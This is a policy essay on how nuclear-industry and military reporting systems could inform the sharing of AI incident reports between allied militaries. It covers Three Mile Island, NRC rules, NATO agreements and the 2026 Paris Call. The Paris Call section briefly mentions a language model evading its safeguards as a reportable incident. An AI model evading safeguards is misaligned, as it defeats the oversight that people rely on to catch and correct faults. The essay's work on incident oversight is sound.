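On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, then stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the event, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, began in almost exactly the same way. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage, but Three Mile Island lost much of its reactor core. Several engineers had worked out from the Ohio event what could go wrong, but none of their warnings reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

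### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Operators at both plants made the same mistake because the same gauge misled them. The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam, keeps a reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators judged how full the whole system was by the water level in this tank. But when the relief valve at the top of the tank sticks open, steam escapes, the pressure falls, and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil and pushes more water up into the tank. The level then rises even though the reactor is losing water.

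At both plants the operators saw the level in the tank rise and cut back the emergency pumps, because they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island the leak continued for over two hours. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

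The control room made the fault harder to spot. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. An indicator light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. A drone boat's operator could make the same mistake by reading "stop order sent" on a display as "stopped".

At least four people had seen the danger coming:

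- An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which supplied both reactors, wrote a month later that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the misleading gauge and sent the results to B&W, the NRC and the NRC's expert advisers.
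- James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept raising the problems at Davis-Besse and finally met two of the five commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

Nobody turned any of this into an instruction for other plants. The B&W engineer wanted clearer guidance for operators, but another department at B&W asked whether leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, and the company had not settled the question when the accident happened. This type of valve had already stuck open nine times at B&W plants, and B&W had not told its customers. NRC experts concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a government study from the 1970s had found that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging. By the time of the accident, American plants had run for a combined total of more than 400 reactor-years, experience that would have taken one plant four centuries to collect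 alone. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that an accident of this kind should have been expected by then.

The Patriot office sent its users a vague warning before the Dhahran missile strike. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent plant operators no warning before the Three Mile Island accident, although they had a report of a near miss, a correct analysis and an easy remedy. More reports would have added little, because no one in the nuclear industry had the duty to decide, by a deadline, whether other plants needed to know.

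Investigators were also lucky that a data recorder captured much of the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC did not require plants to have one, but B&W had installed it temporarily when the reactor started up and had never removed it.

### The industry's own institute

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident and that the commission reported in October 1979. That December, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has two main jobs. It analyses events at every American plant and tells the other plants what to do about them, which is the step that failed after Davis-Besse. It also sends a team, including experienced staff from competing companies, to each plant about every two years to watch people work and grade the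 plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO keeps its reviews confidential, so plant staff can speak fairly openly to the reviewers. The grades from these reviews still have consequences, because chief executives see how their plants compare with others and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can read INPO's material but does not publish it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's event reports from a public-interest group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

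Confidential pressure can be slow to work. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. It could embarrass executives but had no power to close the plant. The closure and a harsh letter from INPO's president to the owner's board finally led to new management.

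Davis-Besse had another near miss. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had warned the industry about this kind of corrosion in 1988, and had recently let the plant postpone an inspection by several weeks. Even with INPO and compulsory reporting in place, people could still fail to recognise a known hazard at a particular plant.

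American nuclear plants each had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and now typically have fewer than one. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed to this decline, but the industry also introduced better training simulators, control rooms and equipment in those decades, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects.

### Reports to the regulator

The NRC's rules on reporting date from 1983. In the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for telephoning the NRC, and *Licensee event report system* covers the written reports that follow. The table pairs some of the events that must be reported with invented military equivalents.

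| Deadline | What a nuclear plant reports | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency, or a deliberate departure from operating limits to protect the public | A commander knowingly uses a system outside its approved limits in a crisis |
| 4 hours | An automatic shutdown of a running reactor | A safeguard stops a drone boat |
| 8 hours | A fault that could have prevented a safety function | A crew discovers that the boat's stop command would not have worked |
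| 60 days | A written account of the event, its causes and the planned remedies | The same, with the model version and logs |

The one-hour rule would suit combat. A plant may break its operating limits in an emergency if it has no other obvious way to protect the public, as long as it tells the NRC promptly. The House's proposed programme for military AI has no such exception. Adding one could let a commander keep using a faulty targeting tool in an emergency, as long as the decision was recorded immediately.

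The eight-hour rule avoids some of the guesswork in the House draft's near-miss clause. It covers faults that could have prevented any of four functions: shutting the reactor down safely, removing heat, controlling radioactive releases and limiting the consequences of an accident. If a cooling pump would not have started, and no other equipment could have done its job, the plant must report the fault, even if the pump wasn't needed that day. Ortega uses this kind of precursor as a model for AI. The rules for new reactor designs, also in the eCFR, define the reporting duty by safety function too, so they can apply to very different machines.

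During an event, operators must also immediately report "plant behavior that is not understood". They do not have to know the cause or categorize it. A similar rule would help a crew whose AI near miss fits none of the military's existing channels.

The written report must include the failed component's manufacturer and model number, how the fault was discovered, and any similar events at the same plant. The narrative has to make sense to a reader who understands reactors but does not know that plant. According to one of its training manuals, the NRC uses the reports to find trends, precursors and problems that may affect many plants. If a report reveals a manufacturing defect that has caused or could cause the loss of a safety function, the NRC also puts it on a public page, *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, so that other owners of the same part can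 check theirs.

In the nuclear system, unlike NASA's aviation programme, reports go to the body that can punish the sender, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This can work because the reports are compulsory, mostly concern equipment, and come from companies rather than individuals. The NRC also has resident inspectors at the plants, so a company that hides a fault runs a considerable risk of being caught.

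One exemption in the nuclear rules would cause trouble in a military version. A plant does not have to report the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was ready to do the job. If an AI system mislabelled fishing nets and a lookout caught the error, a unit could treat the lookout as redundant equipment and skip the report. But plants regularly test their backup pumps, while few units measure how often a lookout catches a wrong label, so a human check should count as a backup only if somebody has tested it.

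The other exemption concerns common-cause failures. Plants must report a single cause that could have disabled safety equipment in different systems. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (Federal Register, 2000) explains that the NRC narrowed its draft of this rule in 2000 after complaints about the burden. The rule now excludes shared dependencies that are an expected result of the approved design. If military rules copied this exclusion literally, they might exempt faults in an AI model from single-cause reporting when officials had knowingly approved both a targeting tool and a drone that ran on it.

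The rapid notices may not last. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish all of them except those for emergencies. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) sets out a compromise from NRC staff that would drop six kinds of notice, including the eight-hour notice about safety functions, but keep the written reports. The staff estimated a net saving of $3.7 million over the life of the rule, or roughly $40,000 for each American reactor. They argued that the dropped notices did not call for prompt action and that inspectors and written reports would keep the NRC informed. One staff member formally objected that the change would shift work onto the resident inspectors and leave the public less informed. An alternative proposed within the staff was to extend the deadline for the safety-function notice instead of dropping it.

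The argument about inspectors has since weakened. In February 2026, NRC staff recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours at plants by 38% (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). That month, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed the notice proposal as part of a wider reform, with a final rule due in November. The White House was still reviewing the draft reform at the start of September (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet*, 2026). On September 11, Hale reported that the NRC had proposed it (*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the published version drops the notices or whether the NRC has made it final.

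Slower notice of a worn pump at one plant may do little harm, but it would matter much more for a fault in an AI model, because a developer can send a faulty update to every user overnight.

### International scales and exchanges

The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to explain nuclear events to the public. Each level is meant to be about ten times more severe than the one below it.

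| Level | Name | Example or typical event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deviation | An event with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in safety equipment, with ample protection left |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Davis-Besse, 2002 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
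| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

At Forsmark, a short circuit outside the plant sent a voltage surge through its electrical systems, and two of the four emergency power supplies did not work automatically. The other two had the same type of equipment and could have failed in the same way. The event was rated only level 2 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale because nobody was hurt and the reactor shut down safely, but it was still an urgent warning for engineers at plants with the same equipment.

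On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, an event that harms nobody and releases no radiation can reach level 3 at most. That limit makes sense for telling the public how worried to be, but it makes the level a poor guide to how much other operators can learn from the event. An AI severity scale would have the same limitation. A patrol boat that nearly fired on fishermen would rank well below a strike that killed them, even if the same fault caused both.

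Countries rate their own events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), and early ratings can be wrong. Japan initially put Fukushima at level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. INES also excludes military events and deliberate attacks.

Engineers learn from each other through a different channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The Nuclear Energy Agency started it in 1980 and now runs it jointly with the IAEA. A coordinator in each country chooses events with lessons for others and submits a technical report on the causes and remedies. Regulators, plant operators and approved technical organisations in the participating countries can read these reports, while the public gets only periodic summaries. The restriction encourages countries to be frank. Members include political rivals such as the United States, Russia and China.

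Countries typically submit fewer than a hundred reports a year, far fewer than NASA's aviation programme receives. The nuclear reports are far more detailed, but each coordinator can leave out an embarrassing event. The system is better suited to sharing finished analysis than to giving urgent warnings.

Nuclear plant operators formed their own international body after Chernobyl. Inserting the control rods to shut down the Chernobyl reactor could briefly increase its power. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed this flaw in 1983. The designers told other plants but did not fix it in time, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Patriot office similarly assumed that its system would not be run for long periods.

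In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which carries out confidential peer reviews like INPO's. Its members are operators, so they can exchange practical advice without negotiating a treaty. However, WANO cannot close a plant, and its reviews did not prepare the Fukushima plant for the tsunami. WANO later extended the reviews to cover emergency planning and some aspects of plant design.

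### Code words for nuclear weapon events

The US military has agreed words for the severity of events involving nuclear weapons, although it keeps most details about the weapons secret. Among them are:

- **Broken Arrow**, an accident such as a fire, an unintended launch or the release of radioactive material, if it creates no risk of nuclear war
- **Bent Spear**, a significant incident that is less serious than an accident
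- **Dull Sword**, a lesser safety problem or deficiency

The code word for a nuclear incident helps determine how quickly and how far a report travels up the chain of command, but only after somebody has noticed the incident. On August 29, 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the warheads were missing. Once airmen in Louisiana noticed them, the Air Force reported a Bent Spear, and the news reached the defence secretary and the president within about a day.

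Similar words for AI could let a unit tell an ally, without revealing the mission or location, that a certain model version had been involved in a serious event. The ally could then check its own systems. Even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear weapon accidents.

Severity labels do not identify a cause, however. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 would have received the most serious label, but an analyst would still have needed to know how the software had classified each aircraft. A missing warhead is also easier to recognise than an invented intelligence source. The American code words serve a single military, so allies using a similar scale would have to agree on the boundaries between levels.

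### How well the comparison fits

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to monitor and that private companies dominate its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because the differences show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, but this group of works is recent. The review cites only Ortega's proposal when discussing incident reporting, and it leaves out works that argue for extending existing international agreements to AI weapons or military decision support. It therefore gives good reasons to study nuclear reporting, but little evidence that a military could copy it.

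Engineers understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. They can calculate which functions keep a reactor safe, so regulators can write a short list of those functions. Nobody can yet do this for everything a language model might do. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, and most run for decades, whereas a developer may replace a language model within months.

A list of safety functions is more practical for the system around the model than for the model itself. For a drone boat, the functions might be staying inside its area, stopping on command, getting a person's approval before firing and keeping a record. These would stay the same when the model changed. A classifier's accuracy is harder to list because it declines gradually, so officials would have to choose the error rate that counted as a failure.

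The other main difference is that a company that hides a fault from the NRC can lose its licence to run its plant, whereas armed forces approve their own AI systems. Congress can withhold money, but it rarely follows a single system closely enough to notice a bad update.

The US Navy's experience with nuclear reactors suggests that a military can regulate itself if the people who enforce the limits have enough expertise and authority. The Navy runs reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers without NRC licences and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. A powerful technical office oversees the reactors' design, crew training and operation. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most commanders who might want an exception stay in their posts. But naval reactors change slowly, and their crews live beside them. The Navy's record is also largely secret, so outsiders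 cannot fully check it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on a common interest that AI companies may not share. After Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and they rarely competed for the same customers. AI developers compete directly for military contracts, and one company's failure can benefit another. An armed force could partly make up for this by requiring its suppliers to join an incident-reporting exchange as a condition of their contracts.

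## Obstacles to sharing between allied governments

Suppose an American patrol boat crew reports that its classifier mistakes fishing boats for missile boats in haze, an American office confirms the fault, and the British and Norwegian navies use the same classifier. Even if the Pentagon wants to warn them, officials must first check whether the report is secret, whether any of it came from another country, whether export law covers it, and whether the contractor has to agree. Lawyers may also ask what a foreign court could do with the report. Allies have arrangements for overcoming most of these obstacles, but many of those arrangements were designed for aircraft.

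### Classification and consent

A classified document carries a level of secrecy and a releasability marking, which shows which foreign governments may receive it. An American document marked NOFORN may not go to any of them, while one marked REL TO USA, GBR may go to Britain. A report normally takes on the strictest markings of anything in it. If the crew attaches one image from a sensor whose range is secret, nobody may be able to release the whole report, even though the useful warning about haze has nothing to do with the sensor.

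The person who writes a report usually cannot decide to release it. Under the Department of Defense directive on disclosing classified military information to foreign governments, commands follow letters that set out what they may disclose. Officials must record every disclosure and refusal, and briefly explain each refusal. They still have more incentive to refuse than to approve, because they can expect blame if a report they approve later leaks, and they will rarely find out which allied crew a withheld report might have helped.

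The directive relaxes these rules in wartime. A senior American commander may disclose information up to top secret to an allied force actively taking part in combined combat operations, if those operations require it. During the air campaign against Iran, this exception might have let American commanders tell Israeli forces about a fault in Maven. The exception depends on who is fighting, so it would have been much harder to use for a NATO headquarters that ran Maven but took no part in the campaign.

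Allies also follow a consent rule: a state that receives information from another may not pass it to a third state, or make it public, without the first state's permission. States share more freely because of this rule, but it makes reports on decision-support tools harder to share, because these tools combine material from many sources. Suppose a report contains intelligence from four countries, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to release it. If they decide independently, there is only a 66% chance that all four will agree. With eight countries, the chance falls to 43%.

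Governments can reduce delays by agreeing on further release when they first share the information, or by leaving the foreign material out of the warning. The second method works for telling a crew what to avoid, but it doesn't help an ally's engineers who need the original input to reproduce the fault.

### The Hull inquest

The death of a British soldier in 2003 shows how the consent rule can keep evidence even from an ally's courts. No AI was involved. On March 28, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a convoy of British light armoured vehicles in southern Iraq. The attack killed Lance Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounded four others, according to Fox News' *Widow of British soldier killed in U.S. friendly fire mishap shown video*. The two pilots had mistaken orange panels on the vehicles for Iraqi missile launchers.

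Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the American inquiry cleared the pilots, while a British board found that they had not followed procedures by attacking without seeking clearance from ground controllers.

One of the aircraft had recorded the attack on video. Hull's family was at first told that no recording existed, according to Press Gazette's *Coroner agrees not to show Sun video at inquest*. When the coroner, Andrew Walker, wanted to use the recording at the inquest in 2007, the British Ministry of Defence refused because the United States considered the recording classified. Press Gazette's *Sun splash sheds new light on US military disclosure row* reports that Walker then adjourned the hearing, saying there was "no choice".

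The Sun newspaper soon obtained the video and published it. Within hours the Pentagon authorised its release to the coroner and the family, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon releases video of deadly friendly-fire attack on British convoy*. Walker still had to accept an American demand not to play it in open court, and Hull's widow watched it in private. In March, Walker ruled that the attack was unlawful and "in that respect it was criminal", as quoted in JURIST's *UK coroner rules US 2003 Iraq ‘friendly fire’ attack that killed soldier* (2007). The Christian Science Monitor's *British verdict* adds that Walker criticised American officials for refusing to cooperate. He also believed the full facts were still unknown.

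*US-UK Friendly Fire Incident*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, defends the ministry on the grounds that the tape belonged to a foreign government and that agreeing to an ally's request about its own property did not make Britain subservient. This is a fair account of the rule, and Britain would want the United States to protect British secrets in the same way. But it does not show that this tape still needed protection almost four years later. The quick release suggests that the tape contained little that was still sensitive, although a leak also removes most of the reason for secrecy. NZ Herald reported that officials on both sides denied trying to hide the details.

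In the Tornado case, the same two militaries had shared evidence openly. One likely reason for the difference is that military investigators wanted the Tornado evidence to prevent another accident, while the inquest was a public hearing that could find an ally's pilots at fault. A government could treat an AI system's logs the same way, sharing them with an ally's engineers within days but never with that ally's courts.

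### Export controls and company secrets

American law restricts the export of some technical information even when it is not secret. The main rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), cover "technical data", which includes information needed to operate, repair, test or modify a weapon. A report explaining why a patrol boat's classifier fails in haze, and how to retrain it, would probably count as technical data. The contractor's engineer could also need approval to talk a Norwegian crew through the repair by phone. A company that breaks the rules can be fined more than $1 million per violation.

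The Pentagon can often send technical data to an ally under a separate exemption for government exports. Export rules are a bigger problem for contractors, which may understand the fault best. The rules do have a legitimate purpose. DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's university for work with foreign partners, describes increasingly sophisticated foreign campaigns to obtain controlled information, and treats companies' intellectual property as something the government should protect.

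In September 2024 the United States eased these controls for members of the AUKUS security pact, so companies and agencies can now send much defence technology to Britain and Australia without a licence. Both sender and recipient must be authorised users, and some technologies are excluded. Canada has an older, separate exemption. In the patrol boat example, the contractor might be able to send repair instructions to London the same day but need a licence to send them to Oslo. The AUKUS exemption does not remove secrecy markings or the need for another state's consent.

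Companies also have commercial reasons to limit sharing. A contractor that is reluctant to report a fault to its own government will be even more reluctant to report it to an ally whose ministry also buys from its competitors. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) partly addresses this by requiring a non-disclosure agreement when an ally needs to show privileged American safety information to its own contractor. The contractor must sign the agreement with the American service involved before seeing the information. The agreement is better at preventing the contractor from passing on documents than from using the ideas in them, because an engineer who has read how a competitor trained its model cannot forget it.

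A model developer could sometimes avoid these problems by warning all of its military customers directly. It would not need one government's permission to tell another about a fault it found in its own unclassified tests, although export rules might still apply. But if it learned of the fault from logs on an American classified network, it could not share the logs' contents. It might have to reproduce the fault with unclassified data before warning anyone else.

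### Weaknesses that reach an enemy

Governments also worry that an enemy will learn about a weakness through an ally. This has happened with other secrets. Herman Simm, a former head of security at Estonia's defence ministry, was responsible for protecting NATO secrets and passed many of them to Russia. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009. An ally's equipment can create a similar risk. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air-defence systems, which American officials feared could gather data on the aircraft.

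AI faults may be especially tempting to exploit. An enemy who learned that a classifier fails in haze could wait for haze and attack with existing weapons. If several allies ran the same model, one leak would expose all of them.

Allies can limit the risk by restricting a warning to the few who need it, as Israel did when it told the Americans about the Patriot's clock. They can also share a remedy without explaining the cause, or delay the details until a repair is ready. Security researchers often delay in this way, giving a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Delay is less attractive when the repair will take months, because the ally will be using the faulty system until then.

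### Courts and public embarrassment

A report sent to an ally may end up as evidence in that ally's courts. In August 2023, a US Marine Corps MV-22B tiltrotor aircraft crashed in Australia. The Naval Safety Command's *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners* recounts that the local coroner took control of the site and kept American investigators away. The coroner also asked to interview American personnel without their commanders' knowledge and contacted relatives of the dead. Under Australian law, the coroner's inquiry could consider criminal charges as well as safety. After several days, the federal government cited a 1963 law on visiting forces, and the coroner handed over the site.

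American rules are meant to prevent this kind of exposure, but they can hinder joint investigations. American investigators are not allowed to promise witnesses confidentiality unless every country on a combined board would protect the American parts of the report roughly as the United States does. A drone operator might therefore speak less freely to a joint board than to an American one. Inviting an ally to help could give investigators more wreckage and logs but a less honest account of what the operator was thinking.

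Such conflicts can arise without distrust between countries. The US Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) calls a joint investigation by American military and civilian agencies "not practical" because the agencies have different rules on witnesses, analysis and releasing information. For example, a witness statement to the civilian accident board can enter the public record, while the same statement to a military safety board may be confidential.

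The country that receives a report can also face legal consequences. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act may share responsibility for it. Suppose the United States told an ally that a targeting tool had repeatedly ranked schools as military sites, and the ally kept supplying intelligence to that tool. After another strike on a school, the ally would find it harder to argue that it had not known of the danger, so its lawyers might prefer to receive vague warnings or none at all.

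It is difficult to measure how much governments withhold out of embarrassment, since they can usually cite secrecy instead. The reported plan to hold back the Minab inquiry until after the midterm elections is a warning sign, because officials who would keep their own voters waiting would probably not send allies the full findings. Countries also differ in how much they want to publish. After an MV-22B aircraft crashed in Norway in 2022, the Norwegians wanted to give the local media as much data as possible, which caused friction with the American investigators.

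### Definitions, versions and formats

Even when allies are willing to share reports, the reports may not match. One country may classify an event as an incident while another classifies it as a hazard. Two navies may also use the same product name for different software, if the contractor removed some functions from the export version or retrained the model on one navy's images.

Allies' wider policies on military AI also differ. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) compared the approaches of the United States and six allies for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and found more agreement than disagreement. For example, all of them stressed existing law and human responsibility. But France and Australia graded the risk of AI systems differently, so a "high-risk" label from one might not mean the same to the other. Stanley-Lockman warned that such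 gaps could make countries less willing to share risks in a coalition. Governments have written new policies since 2021, so the details may be out of date.

Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports a May 2026 warning from Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy. In his hypothetical case, two members each train an AI model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities. The models produce contradictory reports, and a NATO commander has to choose between them. Lynch said NATO lacked agreed standards for training and documenting these models, for showing which model produced a report, and for the level of confidence required before a commander can use it. NATO has 32 national classification systems, and commercial data mostly enters its intelligence systems through "exceptions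 and workarounds". Lynch expected the next three years to decide whether NATO sets its standards before the technology outpaces them.

Lynch was discussing intelligence from maps and satellite images and did not propose a system for reporting incidents, but much the same documentation is missing. To tell whether two countries have seen the same fault, an investigator also needs to know which models they used, what data trained those models and what confidence scores the models gave. Contradictory reports could even help find faults. If one model labels a building as a school and another labels it as a missile store, at least one is wrong, and NATO could ask both countries to check.

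Differences in format are probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because governments can agree on what labels mean without revealing secrets. NATO already has a public standard for medical evidence, STANAG 3318, which sets out the main points doctors should cover when they investigate aircraft accidents, so that countries can exchange comparable information. It applies to both drones and crewed aircraft, and calls for a medical officer to take part in the investigation when possible. A similar standard for AI could call for a specialist in the type of model involved to take part.

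### NATO's flight safety agreements

NATO's standardisation agreements (STANAGs) are the closest thing allies have to a shared system for reporting and investigating accidents. One of the two most relevant, *Exchange of Flight Safety Information* (STANAG 3101, 2016), sets procedures for exchanging safety information about aircraft types, drones and missiles that members use. The other, *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft, Missiles, and/or UAVs* (STANAG 3531, 2013), covers investigations that involve more than one country.

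NATO has since replaced both editions and restricted access to the new ones, so the public can see little more than their titles and dates. The table also includes a companion agreement, NATO's *Flight Safety Co-Operation in Common Ground/Air Space* (2007).

| Agreement | Subject | Latest edition listed | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 3101 | Exchanging flight safety information | September 2021 | Included in the 2016 edition |
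| STANAG 3102 | Preventing accidents when allies share bases or airspace | November 2020 | Not mentioned in the public summary |
| STANAG 3531 | Investigating accidents that involve several countries | May 2021 | Included in the current title |

The agreements have adapted to new technology before. The 2007 edition of NATO's *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft and/or Missiles* (1991) added drones to the title. However, none of the agreements' public titles or aims mention software. An accident caused by a drone's AI would presumably still fall under STANAG 3531 if two countries were involved, because the drone is an aircraft, but a fault in a language model at a headquarters would not. STANAG 3101 is organised around types of aircraft and missile, so a report about a model in one country's drone might never reach an ally that used the same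 model in a boat.

These agreements don't guarantee access to evidence. After the 2022 crash in Norway, American investigators cited STANAG 3531, but the Norwegian investigating authority regarded it as more of a "suggestion". The authority at first kept them away from the site, the flight recorder and a camera belonging to the crew. Norwegian officials accidentally recorded over part of the camera's footage while viewing it. An ally that recovered an American drone could similarly damage its logs by switching it on.

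Relations in Norway improved, and the Americans eventually got access. When an American helicopter crashed in Nepal in 2015, the Nepalese armed forces led a joint investigation without serious disagreement. Nepal is not a NATO member, but it chose to follow the format of STANAG 3531. Naval Safety Command concluded that investigations succeeded only once the people involved had built relationships, and it recommended planning for accidents before an exercise begins. It also noted that there is even less guidance for ground and maritime accidents than for air accidents. A separate agreement, STANAG 1179, covers joint investigations of maritime incidents, so some rules would apply to a patrol boat.

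In the Australian case, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already had a suitable agreement, but Naval Safety Command's investigators discovered it only afterwards.

Allies can also share findings outside a joint investigation. The American instruction on mishaps lets the armed services make agreements to exchange privileged safety information about "similar airframes or systems", a phrase broad enough to include AI. The ally must protect the information, use it only to prevent accidents and provide similar information in return. If the ally fails to protect any of the information, sharing stops until it fixes the problem. The services may never give an ally witness statements made under a promise of confidentiality.

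These agreements need to exist before an accident, because the instruction requires an agreement even for sharing a sanitised report, from which officials have removed anything that identifies the event or its witnesses. Sanitising can also remove useful information. Officials must delete the date and location, even though the location may reveal that a classifier fails in tropical haze. They would have to describe the conditions in general terms instead. The instruction also acknowledges that some well-known accidents are impossible to disguise.

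### Partnerships and shared testing

The AI Partnership for Defense had the right membership for a wider exchange on military AI. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started it in 2020 with 13 countries, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea, and others joined later. Its members discussed responsible use, data and ways to work together, but the partnership was not a channel for reporting incidents. The Pentagon merged the centre into a new office in 2022, and whether the partnership still meets is unconfirmed.

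Older agreements on defence science may be more useful. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) listed American test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, including Britain, Norway, Germany and Australia. These agreements let each side pay to use the other's test sites and send staff to work there. The United States also had a joint testing programme with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If a Norwegian crew reported that the classifier failed in Arctic fog, American engineers could test it in Norway without waiting for a new treaty.

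Stanley-Lockman argued that testing was an important but neglected part of cooperation on military AI. Allies have better reason to trust a system, or a repair to it, if it has performed well at an unfamiliar foreign site than if it has passed only American tests. However, test data can be as sensitive as an incident report, and Stanley-Lockman identified the sensitivity of data exchanges as a challenge. Stanley-Lockman also found that allies in Asia and the Pacific were poorly represented. Japan and South Korea, for example, are not on the paper's list of test agreements.

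### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration promising, among other things, to share alerts about serious incidents. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) asks for "tangible and immediate results" on several subjects, including incident reporting.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, commits signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but its specific promises are weaker. Signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not set a deadline for an alert, name an office to receive it or mention armed forces.

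Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counted six governments among the signatories, while the Dutch list has nine because it also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) noted that the declaration was open to new signatories, which probably explains the difference.

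For military users, the absence of the United States matters most. Six of the nine governments belong to NATO, but much of the AI they would want warnings about comes from the United States. Of the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May, only Microsoft and OpenAI signed. The declaration also focuses on the most capable general-purpose models and on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An alert about a language model that evaded its safeguards would fit this scope well, but one about a classifier that fails in haze probably would not. If the signatories agree on a common way to classify incidents, their defence ministries could still use it.

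Close allies would probably find it easier to share a discovery made with AI than a report of an AI malfunction. If an American company told the US government that its model had found a weakness in cryptography used by both the United States and Britain, American officials would have good reason to brief their British counterparts quickly.

A report of a weakness in cryptography that Britain and the United States both use would be relatively easy to share. Nobody would have died, no operator would face discipline, and both countries would have an obvious interest in replacing the cryptography. Their intelligence agencies have also worked together on codes since the Second World War. A report that an American targeting tool had contributed to civilian deaths would have few of these advantages.

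### The case against wide sharing

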